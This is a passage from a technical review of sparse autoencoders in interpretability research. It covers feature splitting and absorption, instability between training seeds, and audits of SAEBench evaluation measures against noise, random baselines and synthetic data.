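| Board reconstruction | Rises, until features are too rare for their precision to carry over to new games | Rose in SAEs from 4,096 to 8,192 features (Karvonen and colleagues) |
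| Detection with one region | Rises with more candidates, but can fall as concepts split | AUROC rose from 0.889 with 226 regions to 0.937 with 5,796, with a dip on the way, then fell to 0.930 with 18,674 (Rumbelow) |
| Probing with all regions | Rises | Rose from 82 to 90.5 percent of full-activation accuracy between 203 and 20,295 regions (Rumbelow) |
| Coherence on the decoy test | Rises towards a ceiling | About 97 percent with 64 clusters, and only slightly higher with more |
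| Independence | Rises even if each category stays equally redundant | Not reported separately |
| Average of consistency, completeness and independence | Rises, at least through independence | Rose and levelled off at 10 to 20 categories (Venhoff and colleagues) |

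## Wide dictionaries: feature splitting, absorption and change between training runs

Wider SAEs often lose broad features or leave gaps in them, although an SAE, unlike a set of clusters, could in principle add a "dogs" feature and still keep "animals". Two training runs on the same data can also produce largely different dictionaries.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one feature divides into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

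Some of the extra features represent new concepts. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. But Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which only a third of the features in an SAE twice as wide represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Anyone who finds both features can combine them. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with sparse probing, and treat a concept as split if giving the classifier one more feature raises its F1 by more than 0.03.

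### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. In a 16,000-feature SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was not active on the token "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This feature was about five times as strong as the general feature usually was, so it supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature usually did. Deleting it badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but made little difference once the researchers had removed the S component from its direction.

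The words that activate the general feature all start with S, so someone who looked only at them would have no reason to suspect that it fails to activate on "short". A feature that seemed to detect deception could have similar gaps.

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption with first letters because spelling provides an exact label for every word:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations.
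2. Use sparse probing to find the main feature for each letter, or several if it has split.
3. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features is active.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much deleting each active feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
5. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's.

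absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of tokens the probe classifies correctly

For example, suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words starting with S. The main features miss 150 of them, and in 60 of those cases a single narrow feature clearly supplies the first-letter information instead. The absorption rate is then 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. The rule is conservative, since it ignores cases where several narrow features supply the information together or where the main feature is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has already copied the first-letter information to a later token.

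Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench to cover these cases. They multiply each feature's strength by the cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's, which gives its contribution to the letter. Let M be the total contribution of the main features and A the total of the other features that contribute positively. Then

absorption score for a token = A / (A + M)

If the main feature contributes 2 and a narrow one contributes 1, the score is 0.33. The score is 0 if the main features account for the activation's whole component in the probe's direction. SAEBench averages the score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better. With the settings listed in the paper, any active feature that overlaps even slightly with the probe counts towards A, so the score can include accidental overlap as well as absorption.

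Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let P be the direction for "starts with S" and Q the direction for the word "short", where P and Q each have length one and are at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is P + Q, and the activation for any other word starting with S is P. The table compares two dictionaries with two features each.

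| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | P and Q | P and (P + Q)/√2 |
| Strengths on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active features on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" (before multiplying by λ) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The second dictionary works only because "short" always starts with S. If Q could occur without P, it would have to subtract P from its combined feature, which it can't do because an SAE's strengths can't be negative.

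Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four features at right angles. One was active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE's latent for the common feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both, which would reduce its recall to 80 percent.

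Absorption therefore improves the scores that researchers have traditionally used to compare SAEs. It lowers L0 without reducing accuracy, so an SAE with more absorption can look better on a plot of accuracy against L0.

### SAEBench scores by width

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. The table summarises how the scores changed as width increased.

| Measure | Most designs | Matryoshka SAEs |
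|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improved | Improved |
| Automated interpretability | Improved | Improved |
| Feature absorption | Worsened | Worsened slightly |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Worsened | Generally improved |

Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of deletion sizes, which suggests the decline is not just an artifact of SCR deleting a fixed number of features, a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect splitting or absorption, because deleting 20 features leaves more of an unwanted association behind if it is spread over many narrow ones.

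They also trained every width on the same 500 million tokens, so the largest dictionaries may have needed more data. Too little data probably doesn't explain the absorption results, though. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs change what training rewards. Bussmann and colleagues train several nested dictionaries at once, each containing all the features of the smaller ones, and add up their reconstruction errors:

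loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + a term that prevents dead features

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum runs over the sizes of the nested dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues trained a version with sizes of 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 features, the last being the full dictionary.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short". Its squared error on "short" is 1 if the general feature is active, because only Q is missing from the reconstruction, and 2 if the feature is inactive, because both P and Q are missing. The general feature therefore has to stay active, and the "short" feature in a larger dictionary only has to add Q.

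This also helps explain why Matryoshka SAEs look worse on reconstruction. They use two active features on "short" where a standard SAE needs only one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation at the same L0. The early features must also work well on their own, so they can't specialise in reducing the full dictionary's error. But a general feature without gaps is a better detector of its concept, and deleting it removes more of the concept.

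In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that an SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, a Matryoshka SAE kept the general features active where a standard SAE did not.

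Later designs suggest that both the loss of accuracy and the poor results at large widths can be avoided. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange the features in an explicit tree, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Their SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and had lower reconstruction error than TopK SAEs. They also warn that features that occur together need not be related. One feature for times and days was weakly active whenever a feature for words such as "Republican" was, so a test based on activity alone made the "Republican" feature a child of the feature for times and days.

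Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replace the encoder, which computes each feature's strength in a single step, with a method that adjusts the strengths repeatedly, so one feature can weaken when another already accounts for the same part of the activation. On Gemma-2-2B, the method's sparse probing and RAVEL scores kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 features, while those of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs largely levelled off.

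### Covering one feature with many directions

Some features may split because they are not single directions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat splitting as a covering problem. Suppose a feature can take many values in a d-dimensional space, all of length t, and the SAE may use at most k directions for each value. They ask how many directions, N, the dictionary needs to reconstruct every value with an error no longer than ε. If k is smaller than d and the values fill at least a small patch of the space,

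N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough for perfect reconstruction.

For a full circle, d is 2. With one active direction at a time and twelve directions evenly spaced around the circle, the worst-placed point is 15 degrees from the nearest direction, so the error is sin 15°, or 26 percent of the point's length. Twenty-four directions reduce this to 13 percent. With two active at a time, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point exactly. (The theorem allows negative strengths, in which case two directions are enough.)

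The minimum number grows much faster in higher dimensions. With one active direction, halving the error doubles the minimum in two dimensions but multiplies it by 16 in five. K-means error follows nearly the same rule, except that an SAE has one dimension fewer to cover because it can adjust a feature's strength.

The covering argument alone doesn't explain why the months split, since an SAE with dozens of active features could easily use two or three on a ring. But Dalili and Mahdavi show that the standard sparsity penalty favours extra directions even when the dictionary can already reconstruct the feature perfectly. As with absorption, using one direction incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Reaching a point halfway between two perpendicular directions takes a strength of 0.71 on each, for a total penalty of 1.41, while a direction pointing straight at it incurs a penalty of only 1.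 Their proof covers this penalty but not TopK SAEs, which don't use it.

In an existing SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features that respond to the names of months. The 12 most important for representing months supplied only 28 percent of the set's total activation. Their design replaces single directions with groups that each span several dimensions, and one group captured the whole ring of months. In tests on GPT-2, the design had less absorption than SAEs but reconstructed activations less accurately.

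This kind of splitting can mislead anyone who counts features. A dictionary may have a dozen entries for the months because the months form a ring, even though the model does not have a dozen separate concepts.

### Which concepts get their own feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by looking for features that matched members of known categories. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five strongest features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

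Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60 percent of them had a matching feature in the SAE with 34 million features. The researchers compared all three dictionary sizes on 100 to 200 members of each of four other categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

The larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. In all four categories, a concept had a roughly even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live features, so it had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

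The SAEs and Sonnet learned from similar text, so the experiment can't show whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training data or in the model's. A missing feature also doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the concept. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. The 60 percent figure counts only boroughs with a dedicated feature, which is a stricter standard than whether the reconstruction preserves them.

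### Stability between training runs

If SAEs find a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Stability measures how much their features overlap. Researchers pair each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing that maximizes total cosine similarity. They then count the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features between SAEs twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

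Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew wider or more features were active at a time, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

The result is very different for a tiny dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports a test of an SAE with only 15 features, which the researchers used to sort sentences of reasoning into categories. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3 percent) matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886.

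Width is probably part of the explanation, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries. But the small SAE used averages over whole sentences instead of single tokens, and the paper doesn't mention separate encoder and decoder tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. Ghosh and colleagues used the same double test to compare SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full SAE. The table shows the matching results for Gemma-2-2B.

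| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, which is weak evidence that the two features really match. One such pair was a feature for medical words and a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

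Even the stricter figures may be higher than a new seed would give. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (1507 in one case). This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose note a similar problem with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

### Changes in the set of active features

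A different kind of instability can occur within a single SAE when the input changes slightly. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the second sentence to keep the original features and add some for "yellow".

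Instead, between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's features typically disappeared, and the share grew as the researchers added adjectives. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. About 80 percent of those had fallen only slightly below the activation threshold on the noun itself.

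The model may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow", so the result doesn't prove that the SAE is wrong, but it makes lists of active features less reliable. A researcher who compares two texts by their shared features could mistake small changes near a threshold for differences in meaning.

### Arbitrary features or a larger set

Low stability between training runs can be interpreted in two ways. The features may be largely arbitrary, because there are many ways to divide up the activations and the random seed determines which one an SAE finds. Or the model may have far more true features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample of them.

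Several results support the second interpretation. Shared features get better interpretation scores on average, but many features without a match also score well. One unmatched feature in the Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87, and its nearest counterpart in the other SAE was unrelated. The missing London boroughs also show that even a huge dictionary can leave out concepts the model has learned.

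But the simplest version of the sampling idea doesn't fit the data. If all true features were equally easy to find and any two runs shared 42 percent of their features, the chance that a feature from one run was missing from eight others would be 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The sampling idea could explain this only if there were a very large number of features that any one run is unlikely to find. These could be rare concepts, and the features that were active least often were the least likely to recur. However, many unmatched features were active more often than the shared ones.

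When a feature has several dimensions, the directions an SAE learns for it can be arbitrary even if the underlying structure is real. One SAE might cover a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another with the same three rotated by 60 degrees. The closest pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no direction would count as shared, although both SAEs found the same plane.

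Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that found a similar result in trained SAEs. The features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run. If this holds generally, a low match rate greatly understates how much two SAEs agree, and comparing the subspaces they cover would be a fairer test than pairing individual features.

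## Testing the measures: noise, random baselines and synthetic data

Researchers rarely know a real model's true features, but they can still check whether a measure of feature quality behaves sensibly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, lists five properties that a good measure should have:

- It gives nearly the same score when someone runs it again on the same features.
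- Its score rises as an SAE trains.
- It separates SAEs by much more than its own noise.
- It ranks SAEs in the same order when researchers change a setting that shouldn't matter.
- It tracks the truth on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features.

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures: sparse probing, a newer probing suite based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Other researchers have tested measures by applying them to features that are partly or wholly random, which should score badly.

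### Noise on a fixed SAE

Most evaluations involve random choices, such as which features or texts to sample. Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores is noise.

If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two equally good SAEs, each evaluated once, has a standard deviation of s√2. A 95 percent test would normally multiply this by 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses 2.78:

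minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 s

| Measure | Mean score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Larger probing suite, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, deleting 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
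| SCR, deleting 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, deleting 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At this setting, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another on TPP for a single run of each to distinguish them.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the minimum reliable difference. With S runs, it is t × s√(2/S), where t is 2.78 for three runs and 2.31 for five, giving about 2.3 s and 1.5 s. (The paper reports 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from its formula.) For SCR with 500 deletions, five runs would reduce the minimum difference from 0.086 to about 0.03.

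The low noise for automated interpretability applies only to the average over a thousand features. Van der Ben and colleagues found the scores of single features much less stable.

### Scores during training

A measure must distinguish better SAEs from worse ones as well as have low noise, since a measure that gave every SAE a score of 0.8 would have no noise. Chanin therefore trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them repeatedly during training.

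Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score improved with training. TPP improved with 10 or fewer features deleted, but got worse for all four SAEs with 50 or more deleted. SCR also got worse with large numbers of deletions. Even at its usual setting of 10, it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone relying on the scores that fell would conclude that training was damaging the SAE.

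Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign of a bad measure. The decline could partly reflect a real change, though, because Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption, and absorption should make a concept harder to delete. The synthetic tests described below make this explanation less likely for SCR.

MSE separated the four SAEs most clearly. Its spread across them was 14 times its typical jitter from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 5 to 7 times for the larger probing suite and 1.8 times for automated interpretability.

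### Telling similar SAEs apart

In practice, researchers often compare SAEs that differ in only one setting. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, and trained each version from three random seeds. For every score, the paper splits the variance into a part due to the version, a part due to the seed and a part due to the checkpoint:

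signal share = V_version / (V_version + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.2 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores exceeded 0.2: MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, the fraction of features that were not dead, RAVEL's final score, and the larger probing suite at k = 1 and k = 5. The first three measure nearly the same thing, so fewer than seven of these results are independent.

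Nine of the 34 scores picked a different best version for each of the three seeds, but random guessing would do the same for about 13. The four versions may also be about equally good, in which case a measure should not separate them. The experiment shows that most of these scores can't guide this kind of choice, but not which version they should have preferred.

Chanin also used Spearman correlation to compare how different scores ranked the SAEs. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. In the second group, sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10 correlated at −0.4, although both are settings of one measure. Each ranking covers only four SAEs, so individual correlations are imprecise, but an average near zero means a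 researcher could support almost any choice of SAE by picking a suitable score.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score if it is not allowed to learn some of its parts. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Softly frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
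- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

These baselines and ordinary SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens. The table shows results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
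|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The softly frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs.

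The conclusion is reasonable, but the paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The paper compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing scores at k = 1 in 21 and better editing scores in 20.

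Some of the close editing scores between trained and untrained SAEs also mean little. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing would score about the same, so even the trained SAEs barely worked there.

The softly frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A unit-length direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If training points that component at a true feature, the direction's cosine similarity with the feature is about 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a softly frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a partial match may be enough for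 a good score.

A control by Chanin helps explain why the fully frozen decoder does well on probing. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each feature was active on the same inputs but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. A second control used random weights with a threshold that kept L0 the same.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
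|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, deleting 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, deleting 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when features are active, so an SAE's scores on them don't drop even if every decoder direction is wrong. The frozen encoder is a more informative baseline for these two measures than the frozen decoder, which leaves the encoder free to learn. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAE with a frozen encoder kept about 62 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on probing at k = 1 and 66 percent at k = 5. On automated interpretability, only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7.

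In the last column of the control table, a completely random SAE scores 0.744 on the probing tasks, where guessing gives about 0.5. Someone could easily mistake that score for a weak but real result. SCR and TPP fall to about zero for the same SAE, so they can detect total failure even though they are poor at finer distinctions.

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Pythia-1B scored much better on sparse probing and SCR than SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model, but only slightly better on automated interpretability and worse on TPP. They caution against reading too much into the TPP result because TPP relies on probes that are less accurate on a random model.

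Some tasks clearly separate learned features from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to find matching items, including formal mathematics and terms in different languages. It reports that the trained SAE beat a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a test by Makelov and colleagues that uses features to control how a model identifies who received something in a sentence. A frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained dictionaries.

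### Good reconstructions without the true features

On synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They matched the SAEs' settings to the data, with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20.

When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 true features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent, so recovering them was possible. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the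 others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

By a rough calculation, a typical feature in this space has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour, which makes the features hard to tell apart. TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations either, where frozen baselines came about as close to the trained SAE for TopK as for other designs.

*SynthSAEBench* provides a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, which imitate hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Other features tend to occur together. A few features are common but most are rare, and about 34 are active at a time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries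 are probably also smaller than the number of true features.

The benchmark has two main scores for recovery. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures directions. It pairs SAE directions w with true directions d in the same way as the stability tests pair two SAEs, and takes the average similarity over the n pairs:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |w · d|

The second score measures when features are active. It compares each SAE feature with the true feature it matches best and averages the F1 values. An SAE can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, a feature with exactly the right direction that is active on all 100 correct inputs and 100 incorrect ones has a similarity of 1 but an F1 of only 0.67.

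Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery scores despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while both recovery scores fell, so a researcher looking only at explained variance would have wrongly concluded that the SAEs had improved. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations more closely.

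Even when the features are known, the ranking of designs can differ between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery (0.309 with 20 active features) and TopK the highest (0.644). They used a different recovery score and their own training settings, and *SynthSAEBench* did not include TopK, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other.

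### Checking the measures against known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, using five designs at seven levels of L0, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. One probing task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. The test couldn't cover automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the two recovery scores, for concepts built from features that the SAEs were large enough to learn.

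| Measure | Correlation with directions (MCC) | Correlation with firing (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, deleting 10 features | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, deleting 500 features | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, deleting 10 features | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, deleting 100 features | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, deleting 500 features | −0.64 | −0.42 |

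Sparse probing scores best track how well an SAE recovers the true directions, particularly when a concept combines two or three true features. Probing for single features, though, is too easy to tell good SAEs from better ones, since almost every SAE scored above 99 percent at k = 16 while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable at its usual setting. Chanin built the dictionary from the first 4,096 true directions and gave it the exact strength of every feature. With 500 deletions, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. At its usual setting, TPP had no correlation with MCC and a strongly negative correlation with firing. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

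Chanin also tried three altered versions of the data, and the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each version had only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of that range could be chance.

The larger probing suite was the most reliable measure in the audit overall, although the synthetic test used tasks modelled on sparse probing in general rather than the suite's 113 datasets. Chanin attributes the suite's reliability to its larger number of datasets and a more careful way of fitting the probes.

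These findings also weaken the SCR evidence that wider dictionaries have more splitting or absorption, although the separate absorption measure still supports this claim.

### Comparing values of K

Chanin's audit did not vary dictionary width within either group of SAEs, so it can't show how the noise or validity of a measure changes with K. It does help show how large a difference between two values of K should be before it needs an explanation other than noise. For example, Rumbelow's probing accuracy with a single region rose by 2 percentage points as K increased from 203 to 5,129, but in the audit, the minimum reliable difference between two single runs on the same kind of task was 3.5 points. If clusters are about as noisy as the SAE in the audit, the rise could be noise, but five runs at each K would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 points.

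Those runs should repeat the clustering as well as the evaluation, because the clusters can change from run to run, and evaluating one set of clusters five times would miss that variation. In Chanin's comparison of similar Matryoshka SAEs, the training seed accounted for 71 percent of the variance in sparse probing at k = 1, and the version of the SAE for only 5 percent.

Testing many values of K also creates more chances for differences to appear by chance. Ten values give 45 pairs to compare, and about two of those pairs would pass a 95 percent significance test even if K made no difference. It is therefore risky to explain why the K at the highest point on a curve is special unless the peak reappears in new runs.

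More runs can't correct for the advantage of having more candidates, which is why each K needs its own random baseline. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for SAEs trained on image models. They match features to labelled concepts by F1, then subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

adjusted score = score of the trained SAE − score of an untrained SAE

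Suppose coverage rises from 0.40 with K = 1,000 candidates to 0.50 with K = 10,000, while the random baseline rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The adjusted score (coverage minus baseline) falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so the apparent improvement comes from having more candidates. Subtraction can be unfair to a trained dictionary near the top of the scale, where it has little room to improve, so reporting both curves as well as the difference is safer.

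Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and checked whether the matching features responded to the change. Features in larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

K-means has no encoder to leave untrained, but there are natural substitutes, each of which tests something different.

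| Baseline with the same K | What a small gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the activations between clusters, keeping the cluster sizes | The score comes from luck and cluster size |
| Use K randomly chosen activations as centroids, without moving them | Any division into nearby activations would do about as well |
| Cluster the activations of a model with random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |

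The second baseline is likely to be the hardest to beat on purity and coherence, since neighbouring activations often come from the same word.

### Limits of synthetic evidence

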